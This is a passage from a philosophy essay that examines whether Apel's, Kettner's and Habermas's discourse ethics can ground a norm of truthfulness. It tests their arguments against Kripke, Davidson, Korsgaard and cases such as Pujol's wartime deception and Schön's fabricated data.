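Saul Kripke drew a stronger conclusion in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982). Suppose a woman who has never added numbers as large as 57 works out that 68 plus 57 is 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. Her earlier answers fit both operations, and Kripke could find nothing else in her behaviour or mind that settles which one she meant. On his reading of Wittgenstein, people say that she means plus because her answers agree with theirs, and it makes no sense to ask which rule she follows when one considers her alone.

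This is roughly what Apel needs. But even Kripke allows that we could credit Robinson Crusoe with following rules by applying our own tests to what he does, so physical isolation is no obstacle. Simon Blackburn objected in "The Individual Strikes Back" (1984) that a community is no better off than an individual, because it has also given only finitely many answers, which fit more than one rule. It is hard to see why a solution that works for a community would not also work for an individual.

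The community in Kripke's account demands that its members use words as the others do. A liar meets that demand, because he has to use words in their ordinary sense for his hearers to form the false belief he wants them to have. Wittgenstein calls lying a language-game that people have to learn, like any other.

Apel finds a further link in Wittgenstein. If a language works at all, that gives some assurance that people are sincere, because deception succeeds only where sincere speech is normal. That may well be so, though how lying depends on truthfulness is a large question in its own right. The link supports a generalisation about what most speakers usually do, and a single liar can rely on other people's sincerity as a fare dodger relies on other passengers to pay for the train.

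### Learning that one can be wrong

The American philosopher Donald Davidson (1917–2003) thought that a creature without language has no beliefs at all. He set out his reasons in "Thought and Talk" (1975) and "Rational Animals" (1982), and extended them in later essays. They come to this:

1. To have beliefs, one must understand that a belief can be false.
2. To understand this, one must have the concept of an objective truth, of how things are whatever one thinks.
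3. Only communication with another creature can provide that concept.
4. So only those who communicate, or have communicated, have beliefs.

Davidson supports the first two premises with an example about surprise. A man believes there is a coin in his pocket, empties the pocket and finds nothing. His surprise is more than being startled, because he realises that his belief was false. To be surprised in this way, he must have the idea of a belief and the idea that a belief can be mistaken.

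Davidson supports the third premise with a comparison from surveying. Someone bolted to the ground could not tell how far away a distant object was, but two people at different points can find out by comparing their lines of sight. Suppose an adult and a child both respond to a table, and each notices the other's response. The child's thought could be about the table or about the pattern it makes on her eyes, but the point where the two lines of response cross picks out the table. That point also gives the child a standard beyond her own response, because when the two respond differently, one of them may be wrong. Davidson calls this triangulation.

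The first premise is hard to believe of animals. In Norman Malcolm's example, a dog chases a cat towards an oak, but the cat swerves at the last moment and climbs a nearby maple. The dog barks up the oak. Malcolm said, as nearly anyone would, that the dog thinks the cat went up the oak. Davidson asks whether the dog also thinks that the oak is a tree, or that it is the oldest thing in sight, and doubts that these questions have answers. But this shows only that we cannot say exactly what the dog thinks. The dog could also correct its error by going quiet when it sees the cat in the maple, without having any idea of error. Taylor's critics made a similar point about cats.

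For people, the weak point is premise 3. The castaway can compare her own observations from different times and places. She can step onto a sandbank she expected to be dry and get wet, look at a rock from both ends of the beach, or find that yesterday's tide table doesn't match today's water. These seem like opportunities to learthat the world does not always match her beliefs. Davidson wrote that to complete the argument, he would have to show that one can reach the contrast between belief and truth only through truth shared with others, and "I confess I do not know how to show this". He added that he had no idea how else one could reach it.

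Even if Davidson was right, the other person only has to respond to the same object in a way that one can notice and compare with one's own response. He need not be sincere or assert anything. Davidson did hold that we could not interpret people without taking most of their beliefs to be true, but that principle concerns what they believe, not how honestly they report it. A trick might even teach the difference between belief and truth faster than honest conversation would. A child whose brother tells her that the biscuits are in the tin, and who opens it to find a toy spider, learns that something she believed was false.

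### Reasons that other people can share

In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), Christine Korsgaard defends morality by arguing that reasons are public by nature and that each of us can obligate the others. She opposes the view that each person has private reasons, which are reasons only for that person, so that a special argument is needed to make anyone care about the reasons of others. Korsgaard models her reply on the private language argument. A reason, like a meaning, must be something one can get right or wrong. If a reason were only how a person was moved at the moment, that person could never fail to follow it. It therefore "takes two" to make a reason, one to lay down the law and another who can obey or disobey. On this view, reasons are relations between people, or between parts of a person, rather than objects in someone's mind, and language lets us share them as we share meanings.

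Korsgaard thinks ordinary life bears this out. If someone calls your name in the street, you stop, and if you walk on, you know you are ignoring him. When a student asks a professor for a talk, the professor mentions a letter that has to be finished, and they agree to meet at three the next day. In her view, they reason together and make one decision, and neither treats the other's reasons as mere facts to work around.

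If reasons are public in this strong sense, the reasons a liar's victims have for wanting the truth would also count as reasons for the liar. Of the four arguments, only this one has a conclusion about what people owe to one another.

The difficulty is that calling a reason "public" can mean either that other people can understand it or that it gives them a reason as well. The comparison with language supports only the first meaning. A chess player moves her queen because she understands why her opponent wants to take it. Korsgaard could answer that both players want a good game, and that this shared aim underlies their opposing ones. But Pujol shared no such aim with the German officers who read his reports, and he had to understand their reasons in detail to exploit them.

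Her claim that a reason takes two also supports less than it seems to, because in the basic case the two are one person's thinking self and acting self. The castaway, alone on the island, can resolve to check the tide every morning and then fail to, so she both makes the law and can break it.

Reasoning together does not depend on honesty either. The professor may have invented the letter as an excuse to go home. The student still takes it into account, they still agree on three o'clock, and the conversation looks the same from the outside. One may say that this only looks like shared reasoning, since the student is considering a reason that does not exist. I think that is a fair description, but it is already a criticism of the professor's lie. Concluding from it that the professor cannot reason without accepting a norm against lying requires the strong sense of "public", which is what had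 to be proved.

### Reasoners without company

In the twelfth century the Andalusian philosopher Ibn Tufayl wrote a story about Hayy ibn Yaqzan, a boy raised by a gazelle on an uninhabited island. When the gazelle dies, Hayy cuts her open to look for the fault, finds an empty chamber in the heart, and infers that whatever moved the body has left it. By middle age he has worked out much of astronomy and metaphysics, before he first meets another man, who teaches him to speak by pointing at things and naming them.

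Fiction cannot establish that a real child could do this, and a real child without human company would almost certainly do much worse. But the story clarifies where the arguments stand. Many readers find nothing incoherent in Hayy's inferences about the heart. Davidson would have to say that they are not inferences, and Apel would have to say that Hayy is in silent discussion with people whose existence he has never suspected. Apel can say this because his community includes merely possible speakers. But if such a community exists wherever anybody thinks, belonging to it can hardly require honesty towards anyone in particular.

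Experiments with animals and infants provide real evidence, though it is more modest than the story. Josep Call (2004) let great apes choose between two cups, one of which held food. When he shook the empty cup and it made no sound, some apes picked the other one, as though they had reasoned that the food must be there. Nicoló Cesana-Arlotti and colleagues (2018) showed infants of twelve and nineteen months two objects with identical tops. Behind a screen, a cup scooped up one of the objects, leaving only its top visible, and then the other object came into view. The infants looked longer when the cup turned out to hold the wrong object, which suggests they had worked out by elimination which one it should hold.

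Neither result is decisive. An ape could simply have learned to avoid silent cups. Shanti Mody and Susan Carey (2016) gave children a harder task with four cups, in which they had to see that one cup was certain to hold a sticker and others only might. Children of two and a half failed, while those of three and over succeeded. Infants have also spent plenty of time around other people, even if they do not yet talk. Still, children seem to start drawing conclusions some time before they take part in argument. A defender of step 2 can limit it to reasoners who understand what they do as giving reasons, but the step then covers only a particular, mostly human kind of reasoning, and even some humans report no inner speech with which to hold the inner conversation.

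All four arguments also make it easy to confuse needing other people to *learn* to reason with needing them to reason *now*. In a passage Kettner quotes, Apel brings the two together by saying that anyone who argues presupposes both a real communication community, whose member he became by growing up in it, and an ideal one that could fully understand his arguments and judge whether they are true. The real community explains how he came to argue. Nearly everyone agrees that people learn to reason from others, and many would add that they could not learn it from others who lied to them constantly. But a swimmer who needed an instructor as a child can swim alone as an adult, and needing others to learn to reason likewise doesn't show that a person needs them to reason now.

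Davidson's view makes thought's dependence on the past especially clear. In 1987 he imagined lightning striking a tree in a swamp and by chance turning it into an exact copy of him. He said this creature, known as Swampman, would have no thoughts, because it lacks the history of dealing with people and things that gives thoughts their content. The last survivor of a plague would have that history, so by the same reasoning she could go on thinking until she died.

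Williams suggests that other people may matter in a subtler way. He thinks the mind, left to itself, drifts among wishes, fancies and half-formed opinions. These become settled beliefs partly because other people ask us what we think and then rely on the answer. We learn to present ourselves to them, and so to ourselves, as people with a fairly steady outlook. If belief develops this way, sincerity helps make people into thinkers. This is an attractive account of childhood, and perhaps of adult life too, since people who never have to answer to anyone can become strange. But someone who has developed a steady outlook can still lie consistently.

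Only the part of step 2 about possible speakers remains. Anyone who thinks something is true must allow that another person could show her to be wrong, and she has no good reason to disregard an objection because of who makes it. This norm governs how she listens, so Pujol could follow it fully, hearing out every objection to his own beliefs fairly, and still send the Germans false reports.

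## Apel's argument that every arguer accepts truthfulness

Apel thought that people who submit their claims to other people's objections have accepted a duty to be truthful as well as a duty to listen. He set out the argument in "The A Priori of the Communication Community and the Foundations of Ethics", which he gave as a lecture in 1967 (Werner 2003, *Diskursethik als Maximenethik*) and published in 1973. "A priori" here means what arguers must take for granted whatever they are arguing about. The essay's most direct remark on lying is one sentence long, and most of the argument consists of the steps leading up to it.

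### From science to a community of arguers

Apel argued against the view that science is objective and ethics is not. Lightbringers' notes on the essay give the reasoning he found for this view in analytic philosophy. Nobody can derive norms from facts, and science deals only with facts. But only science provides objective knowledge, meaning knowledge that is valid for everyone, so no system of ethics can be valid for everyone. The Argentine philosopher De Zan, in *Karl Otto Apel y el problema de la fundamentacion de la etica*, explains that Apel saw this view as more than a theory, because it suited societies in which experts ran public life by technical rules and left moral convictions to each person's conscience.

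Apel asks what scientists have to accept before they can establish any facts, rather than trying to derive norms from facts. His answer is that they have to accept some ethical norms as valid for everyone. De Zan points out that these norms might bind only people who want to do science, much as the rule about sterile instruments binds only people who want to operate. Apel therefore extends the claim from science to every kind of argument, since even an opponent with no interest in science has to argue in order to dispute it.

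Apel argues that anyone who wants to know whether they have reasoned correctly has already accepted certain moral norms. He holds that nobody can check the validity of an argument without presupposing a community of people who are able to reach agreement, and that such a community could not check anything unless its members observed those norms. He includes solitary thinkers by treating their thought as an internal dialogue. De Zan, adapting a remark of Kant's, says that even the devil can be logical. A swindler can also make valid inferences, so logic alone does not supply the norms.

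By the end of the essay, Apel has derived a whole ethics from this. People who want to settle a question by argument have to give up other ways of getting agreement, such as force and bargaining. De Zan describes a bargainer who offers A in return for B and threatens X if he doesn't get it. Bargaining like this may end a strike, but it cannot show whether a theory is correct. Agreement alone is not enough either. In his later essay in Benhabib and Dallmayr's collection, Apel mentions mafiosi who agree that they want an undisturbed drug trade, at the expense of people who had no say.

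Apel arrives at the principle that the communication community must concern itself with every human need that people can reconcile with everyone else's by argument. According to *Discourse Ethics beyond Apel and Habermas*, he reaches it by also assuming that one should not sacrifice an individual human interest unnecessarily. It is hard to see why arguing should commit anyone to that, since two people can argue about a chess endgame without taking any view on human needs. A norm of truthfulness is less demanding, and it may hold even if the broader principle does not.

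### The passage on lying

De Zan quotes the passage in Spanish translation. Apel has just said that justifying our thoughts presupposes a community whose members observe some basic moral norms. He says that lying, for example, would evidently make dialogue between arguers impossible, as would refusing to engage with other people's criticism or to explain one's own arguments. In short, the community's members presuppose that they all recognise one another as participants with equal rights.

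Apel offers lying as an illustration, claiming that it would make dialogue impossible, but he supports this only with the word "evidently." Whether he is right depends on how much lying he has in mind. A single lie does not make dialogue impossible. Around 2000, Jan Hendrik Schön, a young physicist at Bell Laboratories, published a series of sensational results on transistors made from organic molecules. Other laboratories tried and failed to reproduce them. In 2002 physicists noticed that graphs from supposedly different experiments showed exactly the same random noise, and an investigating committee found that he had fabricated data. Schön's lies wasted a great deal of other people's time, but physicists went on arguing throughout and exposed him through their arguments.

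If everybody lied all the time, hearers would stop treating statements as evidence of what speakers believed, and many kinds of argument would no longer work. But this does little to show that any particular lie is wrong. A seminar would have no discussion if everybody only listened, even though a participant who only listens does nothing wrong.

De Zan reads Apel differently, as describing a person who deceives others on principle, whenever it is convenient, and does not recognise truthfulness as a norm. De Zan argues that such a person could not reason coherently even on his own, because he would have no standard for judging his deceptions to be deceptions. Ordinary liars accept the norm but make exceptions for themselves, and De Zan quotes Apel as saying that this is what the devil lives on.

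This reading explains how Apel can say that every arguer accepts truthfulness while knowing that arguers lie. It is less successful against someone who lies on principle. Pujol needed the concepts of truth and belief to keep his lies consistent, but he did not need to think lying was wrong. Poker players likewise know when they are bluffing without having to think bluffing is wrong.

Apel's remark about equal rights is more promising. If people who argue grant their hearers the same chance they have to judge the matter, a liar takes back something he has granted. Schön, for example, could judge other physicists' papers by measurements they had really made, but they had to judge his by measurements he had made up. This argument works against even a single lie, without assuming that dialogue would otherwise be impossible. It still depends on the claim that arguers must grant one another this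 kind of equality, which Apel believed nobody could dispute without contradiction.

### Albert's trilemma and Apel's answer

Apel wanted norms that no opponent could reject, and Werner gives a reason for wanting them. In everyday life people make moral demands on credit, trusting that someone could justify them if necessary. If nobody could justify them, even in principle, to a sceptic who accepts no demand without a reason, Werner thinks moral philosophy would be trading in bills that nobody can redeem. (Banks no longer redeem banknotes for gold, of course, and people still accept them.)

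The German philosopher Hans Albert (1921–2023), a follower of Karl Popper, argued in his *Treatise on Critical Reason* (1968) that nobody could provide a justification of this kind. Suppose someone asks why arguers ought to be truthful and is told that lying to one's hearers is unfair. She can then ask why arguers ought to be fair. The justification never ends if each answer needs another, goes in a circle if one of the answers is that arguers ought to be truthful, and ends in dogma if the other person at some point refuses to give more reasons. Albert called this the Münchhausen trilemma, after the baron who claimed to have pulled himself out of a swamp by his own hair. He concluded that we should stop looking for foundations and treat every claim as a hypothesis open to criticism.

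De Zan quotes Apel's account of this position, which holds that even the choice to be reasonable rests on a decision that no reasons can support. One could equally well decide against it, for instance by refusing to argue. Apel replies that nobody decides whether to be reasonable from outside reason. Someone who deliberates about the choice is already weighing reasons. That seems right about people who deliberate, though some people refuse to argue without thinking about it.

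Apel answers the trilemma by rejecting the assumption that every justification must derive one statement from others. He admits that the trilemma is inescapable if that assumption holds, but says that to assume this from the start is itself dogmatic. He thinks a principle can also be justified by showing that nobody can dispute it without using it. One of his examples is a speaker who asserts as true that she has no obligation to recognise all possible arguers as having equal rights. Apel thinks that by asserting this as true she has already recognised them.

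*Discourse Ethics beyond Apel and Habermas* gives Apel's two conditions for the ultimate justification of a claim. Arguing against the claim must involve a performative contradiction, and any attempt to prove it by deduction must beg the question. Apel takes this circularity to show that nobody can do without the claim, although logicians normally regard a circular proof as a failure. Rähme considers the second condition superfluous, since Apel seems to believe that every claim that meets the first also meets the second.

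Apel claims to have found conditions that arguers cannot call into question without contradicting themselves. The phrase "ultimate justification" suggests instead the last link in a chain of reasons, which he was not looking for. Boehler, who belongs to Apel's school and shares his aims, calls the phrase misleading in *Was gilt* (2019).

He is right that using a principle need not make an argument for it circular. Someone can prove in English that English is suitable for proofs, using only premises about grammar and vocabulary. For the same reason, though, it is doubtful that truthfulness meets his second condition. A utilitarian might derive a norm of truthfulness in argument from the harm that lies do. She may state each premise sincerely, and so follow the norm as she argues for it, but none of her premises is that arguers ought to be truthful, so her proof does not beg the question, even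 if it is a bad one.

The first condition is more important, and truthfulness does not clearly meet that either. The poker woman contradicts herself only if asserting something already obliges her to be truthful. Equal rights meet the condition more clearly, at least where they mean that everyone's objections get a hearing. But the argument from equality against lying also requires a right to hear what the speaker really believes, and the woman can deny that right while answering every objection anyone puts to her.

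### Whether fallibilism applies to itself

Albert replied in *Transzendentale Träumereien* (roughly "transcendental daydreams", 1975). He argued that Apel was still caught in the trilemma, because he had chosen dogma by declaring certain presuppositions of argument beyond criticism. Claims about what arguers must presuppose can be wrong, and the history of transcendental arguments gives some support to this worry. Kant thought that space as we experience it had to obey Euclid's geometry, but physicists now describe gravity with a geometry that isn't Euclidean.

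Apel turned the objection against Albert's own principle that all claims are fallible, meaning that any of them could be mistaken. If the principle doesn't apply to itself, at least one claim could not be mistaken, and the principle is false. If it does, the principle could be mistaken, and there may be infallible claims after all. Apel concluded that unlimited fallibilism makes no sense.

The first half of this dilemma is sound, but a fallibilist can accept the second. If the principle could be mistaken, there may be infallible claims, but it doesn't follow that there are any. Here "could" means only that nobody has ruled out the error. An accountant who has added up a long column of figures can reasonably say that her total could be wrong, even if it is right and the figures could never have added up to anything else. Similarly, a fallibilist can say that he hasn't yet met an infallible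 claim and doesn't expect to, and can ask Apel to propose some.

Apel has a better argument, which draws on Wittgenstein's late notes *On Certainty*. Doubting something requires reasons, and people can use reasons only if they take certain things for granted, such as that there is a difference between a good objection and a bad one. Anyone who doubted everything at once would have no usable reasons for doubt. So criticism depends on some things that the critic does not criticise.

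Fallibilists often answer with Otto Neurath's comparison of inquirers to sailors who have to rebuild their ship on the open sea. The sailors cannot take the whole ship apart, but they can replace any plank while standing on the others. Apel would say that they cannot replace a few of the planks, because they need them for every repair. He may be right that inquirers cannot give up the distinction between good and bad objections, since nobody could give a good reason for abandoning it.

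Arguers seem able to question the norm of truthfulness without relying on it. Two lawyers who have long suspected each other of arguing in bad faith could have a useful discussion about whether bad faith is wrong. Each would check the other's reasoning for gaps and give no weight to professions of sincerity. They would have to rely on logic, the meanings of words and their own judgement, but neither would have to assume that the other was being truthful.

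Apel allowed that philosophers may have to correct their descriptions of what arguers presuppose. He insisted that they would rely on those same presuppositions in making the correction. This protects the presuppositions, whatever they are, but it doesn't establish that truthfulness is one of them, since by Apel's own account a philosopher's description of it as one may need correcting.

Werner reports that by the early 2000s, caution had largely replaced the optimism about justifying morality that philosophers had felt until the early 1980s. Habermas had moved further and further from Apel's claims, and Friedrich Kambartel had turned against the discourse ethics he once defended. Rähme changed his mind too, saying in a footnote that he defended ultimate justification in his early publications but no longer finds his reasons convincing. He refers readers to Niquet, who came from Apel's camp,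 and to the philosopher Geert Keil for the main objections.

Rähme gives up only part of Apel's view. He still thinks that performatively inconsistent attempts at assertion fail, and he defends a restricted form of the inference that the statement is false when the attempt fails in this way. He no longer claims that this inference is infallible, but points out that a philosophical argument can be good without being infallible.

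On these terms, Apel's defenders could still charge people who deny the norm of truthfulness with a performative contradiction. But they would first have to argue by ordinary means, against people with other views of assertion, that people ought to believe what they assert.

### What argument is for

Apel says that lying would wreck argument but explains very little about how argument works. Kettner makes this complaint about both Apel and Habermas, and tries to fill the gap by asking what argument is for. People argue for many purposes, such as to insult each other or to keep the upper hand. But having an impartial way to settle disagreements is especially important for creatures who often disagree about what to believe. Kettner defines argumentative discourse by this aim. Its participants try to agree, on the strength of reasons alone, on how good the reasons for their conflicting claims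 are.

Kettner calls the aim of discourse constitutive, because people who dropped it would no longer be engaged in discourse in the full sense, even if they went on exchanging arguments. Silencing a critic, buying her approval or wearing her down through social pressure may end a dispute without settling who was right. Anyone who thinks Kettner has picked the wrong aim would have to persuade others by giving reasons, and would then be pursuing the aim he describes.

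Participants test a disputed reason against reasons they dispute less. Suppose someone defends what she did as prudent and morally permissible. Her critic replies that morality is irrelevant and that her reason was poor by the standard of prudence alone. They now need further reasons to discuss which standard applies. They may never agree, but Kettner counts it as progress if they come to understand why they disagree and which beliefs they still share.

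To find out what discourse presupposes, Apel imagines removing a requirement and asks whether the participants could still see themselves as pursuing the aim of discourse. He finds four requirements that they cannot do without.

- **Equal standing.** Participants must take one another as seriously as they take themselves when it comes to judging reasons. Otherwise they could make any conflict disappear by discounting the person who raised it.
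- **Competence.** They need enough command of language, and enough ability to think, to follow what is going on.
- **Consistency.** They must avoid open contradictions. If contradictions were acceptable, a reason against a claim would never give anyone cause to revise it.
- **Openness.** No outside authority may decide what they discuss, when they discuss it or who takes part, and no conclusion is closed to later review.

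Only some of these concern morality. Those that do mostly require participants to treat each other as free and equal partners whose objections count, and to share responsibility for keeping the discussion open. Kettner thinks this morality is as secure as the practice of argument, but too thin to compare with common-sense morality. He regards deciding to live by it outside argument as adopting one moral outlook among others.

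### Adding truthfulness to the list

Truthfulness is not among Kettner's four requirements. He lists it as one of the validity claims that speakers raise, and he says that a person who claims the right to assert whatever suits her commits a performative contradiction, but he does not derive truthfulness from the aim of discourse. It is also missing from the conditions that the American theologian Schubert Ogden quotes from one of Apel's later essays in *The Notebooks of Schubert Ogden*. These include free access to all the relevant evidence, a sufficiently clear common language and certain rules of argument. Kettner offers his four requirements only as a start, and his own test can show whether truthfulness should be added.

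In many debating societies, speakers do not choose which side they argue for. A student may make an excellent case for a view she thinks absurd, and the audience can learn as much from it as from a believer's speech. She deceives nobody, because everyone knows she did not choose her side. But even if she let people think she believed what she was saying, her arguments would be just as good. At most, some listeners might give them a little extra weight because she seemed so sure. So agreement on the strength of reasons does not depend on whether the people presenting them believe them.

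Judges in a debate say which side made the better case. If they choose their friends' side over the side that argued better, the debate produces the wrong result. Kettner's discourse has no separate judges, so every participant has to judge the arguments. For him, a rational consensus is a shared conviction that rests on reasons. If one participant says "You've convinced me" only because she wants to go home, the conviction isn't shared, and the others are wrong to think they have reached a consensus. Participants can't tell whether they have reached one unless they all say truthfully whether they are convinced.

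The aim also requires truthfulness about facts that only the speaker can know. Schön's readers evaluated his reasons competently and changed their minds in response, but the measurements he reported did not exist. A lie can mislead someone whose judgement is sound, which makes it different from the threats and social pressure that Kettner excludes, since threats bypass judgement. Apel's condition of free access to the evidence covers lying well, because a liar withholds evidence while seeming to share it.

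So Kettner's aim does support a norm of truthfulness, though a narrower one than saying only what one believes. It covers a participant's verdicts and testimony but leaves her free to defend positions she does not hold. The poker woman wants her hearers to accept her comparison because it is a good one, so she would not get what she wants if they only pretended to be convinced. She therefore needs truthful verdicts from them, and if she also regards them as partners with equal rights, she can hardly claim an exemption for herself.

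She could reply that she would like her hearers to be truthful but does not think they owe it to her, just as a poker player would like to see the other players' cards. Equal standing in Kettner's sense does not rule this out, because it requires her to take her hearers seriously as judges of reasons, and liars often do that. Schön, for example, had to take other physicists very seriously to produce data that would satisfy them. To answer her, Kettner would have to say that people who pursue a common aim owe each other whatever the aim requires. Many people would accept this about a rescue party or an orchestra, but as a moral claim about cooperation in general, it would need its own defence.

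The norm also applies only to those who share the aim. Apel usually speaks of people who argue "seriously", and Kettner's definition shows how much depends on that word. A lobbyist who cites invented figures to a parliamentary committee is arguing in the everyday sense, but he wants the committee to vote his way and does not care whether its members end up with well-founded beliefs. In Kettner's terms, he was never taking part in discourse, even if everyone else in the room was, so he can lie without giving up an aim he had adopted.

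## Habermas's rules of discourse

Apel's argument applies only to people who argue in earnest, so it does not cover the lobbyist. Habermas starts instead from ordinary requests and remarks. He holds that speakers vouch for their truthfulness whenever they make one, and that the rules of argument apply only once a hearer objects.

### Three grounds for refusing

Habermas's main work, *The Theory of Communicative Action* (1981), gives the example of a professor who asks a student in a seminar to bring her a glass of water. The student might refuse by disputing something she assumed to be true, saying that the nearest tap is too far away for him to get back before the seminar ends. He might dispute that the request is right, saying that professors shouldn't treat students like employees. Or he might dispute her truthfulness, accusing her of only wanting to make him look bad in front of the others.

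A professor who asks for water isn't stating a belief, so Habermas needs a slightly wider notion of truthfulness, one that requires speakers to have the wishes and intentions they express. For assertions, this amounts to saying only what one believes. A customer who tells the used-car dealer "You don't believe that yourself" rejects his statement about the car's previous owners as untruthful, even if she doesn't know how many there were.

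According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Habermas took the threefold scheme from Karl Bühler, who held that speech always relates to the world, to a hearer and to the speaker. Habermas adds that speakers implicitly guarantee that they could give good reasons for what they say. He recognised that truthfulness fits this part of the theory badly. The professor can give reasons for thinking that there is a tap nearby, or that professors may ask students for small favours. But if the student thinks she is insincere, he can also doubt whatever she says in her defence. Habermas concluded that speakers can make their sincerity credible only by acting consistently with their words, for instance if the professor drinks the water.

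Habermas defends his list by pointing out that hearers can always reject a speech act on these three grounds. Andreas Dorschel replied that they can also object to its volume or style. Habermas might answer that a student who complains about shouting is disputing whether it is right to shout. But most people think lying is wrong too, so by the same reasoning an accusation of insincerity would also be a complaint about rightness, and only two claims would be left. Kesselring (2017) notes in *Dialogue and Ethics* that Habermas had earlier counted intelligibility as a fourth claim, and that Apel followed him. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that Habermas assumes there are exactly three claims without showing it. This does little harm to the norm of truthfulness, since a longer list would still include it, but Habermas needs some reason for including it other than the supposed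 threefold structure of language.

Joseph Heath's objection is more damaging. Habermas holds that we understand a speech act when we know what would make it acceptable. He adapted this from the British philosopher Michael Dummett, who thought we understand a sentence when we know what would justify asserting it. Dummett's view helps explain how people understand sentences that are new to them, such as "The bishop left his umbrella in the piano". They know what each word contributes, so they can work out what would justify asserting the sentence. Heath points out that this explanation works for the content of what people say but not for what they do in saying it, because requesting, warning and promising aren't built from smaller parts in the same way. He suggests that the claim to truth may be the only claim that belongs to the meaning of an utterance.

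If Heath is right, the customer fully understands the dealer's sentence once she knows what it takes for a car to have had one owner. She doesn't need to know whether the dealer believes it. Habermas could then no longer say that people commit themselves to truthfulness simply by saying something meaningful. He could reply that the customer has to recognise the dealer's words as an assertion, rather than a joke or a line from a play, and that this involves seeing that the dealer presents himself as believing them. That is plausible, but she can see this without knowing whether he is sincere. A norm of truthfulness would have to come from the practice of asserting or arguing, and Habermas would need a separate argument for it.

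### The three levels of rules

If the student and the professor cannot agree about the tap, they can look for it. Other disagreements need more discussion, and Habermas describes argument as a kind of court of appeal that people turn to when everyday communication breaks down. He thinks everyday communication is reasonable only because people can turn to argument in this way. Steinhoff (2009), in *The Philosophy of Jürgen Habermas*, denies any essential connection between the reasonableness of everyday communication and the possibility of argument. People do often cooperate sensibly without being ready to defend what they say. If Steinhoff is right, showing that a rule holds in argument is not enough to show that it holds in conversations where nobody is arguing.

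Habermas set out the rules of argument in a 1983 essay, "Discourse Ethics: Notes on a Program of Philosophical Justification". He took most of them from the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy and arranged them on three levels. He offered them as a sample, not a complete list.

| Level | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Logic and meaning | To keep arguments coherent | Speakers may not contradict themselves. Different speakers may not use the same expression with different meanings. |
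| Procedure | To make argument a search for truth | Speakers may assert only what they believe. Those who dispute something that is not under discussion must give a reason for doing so. |
| Process | To keep out coercion and inequality | Everyone who can speak and act may take part. Everyone may question any assertion, introduce any assertion, and express attitudes, desires and needs. Nobody may use coercion to prevent others from exercising these rights. |

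The rule of truthfulness is on the second level, and the rights on the third level do not imply it. The physicist Schön respected those rights while presenting fabricated measurements. He let anyone question his results and present their own, and he threatened nobody. So Habermas has to defend the rule of truthfulness separately.

### Convincing someone with lies

He does this in the same essay with the example of a speaker who reports that he finally convinced someone of something by lying. Habermas considers this report nonsensical. To convince people, he says, is to get them to accept a view for good reasons, so a liar can at most talk them into it. (German has separate verbs for convincing someone, *überzeugen*, and talking someone into something, *überreden*.) Anyone who defends the report has to give reasons for it, and so enters an argument. Habermas thinks that anyone who enters an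 argument accepts that nobody can convince an opponent by lying, which contradicts the report.

In English, at least, it sounds natural to say that in June 1944 Pujol helped to convince the Germans that the Normandy landings were a diversion and that the main attack would come near Calais. Habermas could insist that Pujol only talked them into it, because the reasons he gave them were bad. The poker woman can accept this distinction and still think it is acceptable for debaters to talk people into things, and she can defend that opinion with reasons she considers good. The meaning of "convince" doesn't make it wrong to talk people into things instead.

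Even in Habermas's strict sense, it seems possible to convince people by saying what one does not believe. The American philosopher Jennifer Lackey describes a schoolteacher who rejects evolution on religious grounds but thinks she has a duty to teach what the scientific evidence supports. She tells her pupils that human beings evolved. Suppose she also takes them through the evidence, and they come to believe in evolution for good reasons. On the usual definition she is lying, but her opinion does not weaken the evidence, just as a debater's private views do not weaken the debater's case. Leaving aside facts that the pupils cannot check, the concept of convincing supports only a rule that speakers should give good reasons.

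### Identifying the rules and justifying them

For Apel, a performative contradiction shows that a norm is beyond dispute. Habermas seems to have started with a similar aim. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a report by Christoph Lumer that the original manuscript of the 1983 book attempted an ultimate justification, which Habermas dropped from later versions. In the published essay, Habermas uses the test of performative contradiction only to help identify the rules people already rely on when they argue.

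Knowing how to do something is different from being able to describe it. To turn left, a cyclist first steers slightly to the right, but most cyclists don't know they do this and can describe turning incorrectly even though they ride with ease. Habermas thinks arguers are in much the same position. They argue confidently, but a philosopher who writes down their rules is putting forward a hypothesis. Apel also allowed that philosophers might have to correct such descriptions, but he and Habermas disagreed about what the best description could achieve. Michalska (2019) explains in *Does Philosophy Require De-Transcendentalization* that Apel thought the principles uncovered by philosophical reflection were binding on all discourse and social practice, whereas Habermas denied that such reflection is a final authority over what people say and do. Michalska thinks Habermas still needs Apel's ideal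 community of arguers to support his own scheme of validity claims.

In the introduction to Habermas's *Moral Consciousness and Communicative Action* (1990), the philosopher Thomas McCarthy defends the more modest approach. He complains that critics confuse universal claims with transcendental ones. Physicists make claims about the whole universe while accepting that they could be wrong, and a claim about how all people argue can be universal in the same way.

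This modesty makes the rule of truthfulness easier to challenge. If the rule is a hypothesis about what competent arguers accept, competent arguers who seem not to accept it are evidence against it. Apel can tell the poker woman that she has contradicted herself and must be mistaken about her own commitments, whereas Habermas has to ask whether he has described those commitments correctly. He might still decide that he has, as linguists sometimes conclude that speakers are wrong about their own grammar. But he would need to show that a description with the rule better explains how people like her actually argue than one without it.

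### Why there is no substitute for speech

Habermas still thinks that the rules are unavoidable in a weaker sense. In the opening essay of the 1990 book, he says that Kant's transcendental method consists in showing that certain mental operations have no substitute. He rejects Kant's ambition of laying the foundations of the sciences once and for all, since he thinks philosophers should not "play the role of usher", but he keeps the idea that some things have no substitute and applies it to language. He argues that people in modern societies have no alternative to talking if they want to pass on knowledge, bring up children and agree on what to expect of one another. Markets coordinate buyers and sellers through prices, but prices could not replace talking in raising a family.

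The necessity is weak because it depends on facts that could have been different. A species of mind readers might not need to speak at all, and its members could hardly lie to one another. Human beings have to speak, and Habermas uses this against a sceptic who refuses to argue. Aristotle's silent opponent could still act without speaking, but Habermas's sceptic has to live with other people and talk to them. In the 1983 essay, Habermas says that the sceptic could avoid this only through suicide or serious mental illness.

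This is a reasonable reply to someone who proposes to give up communication. It less clearly supports every rule on Habermas's list, because a practice can be indispensable even if some of its rules are not. Every city needs traffic rules, for example, but they don't have to include driving on the left. Similarly, people cannot do without argument, but they might be able to argue under a different rule about truthfulness.

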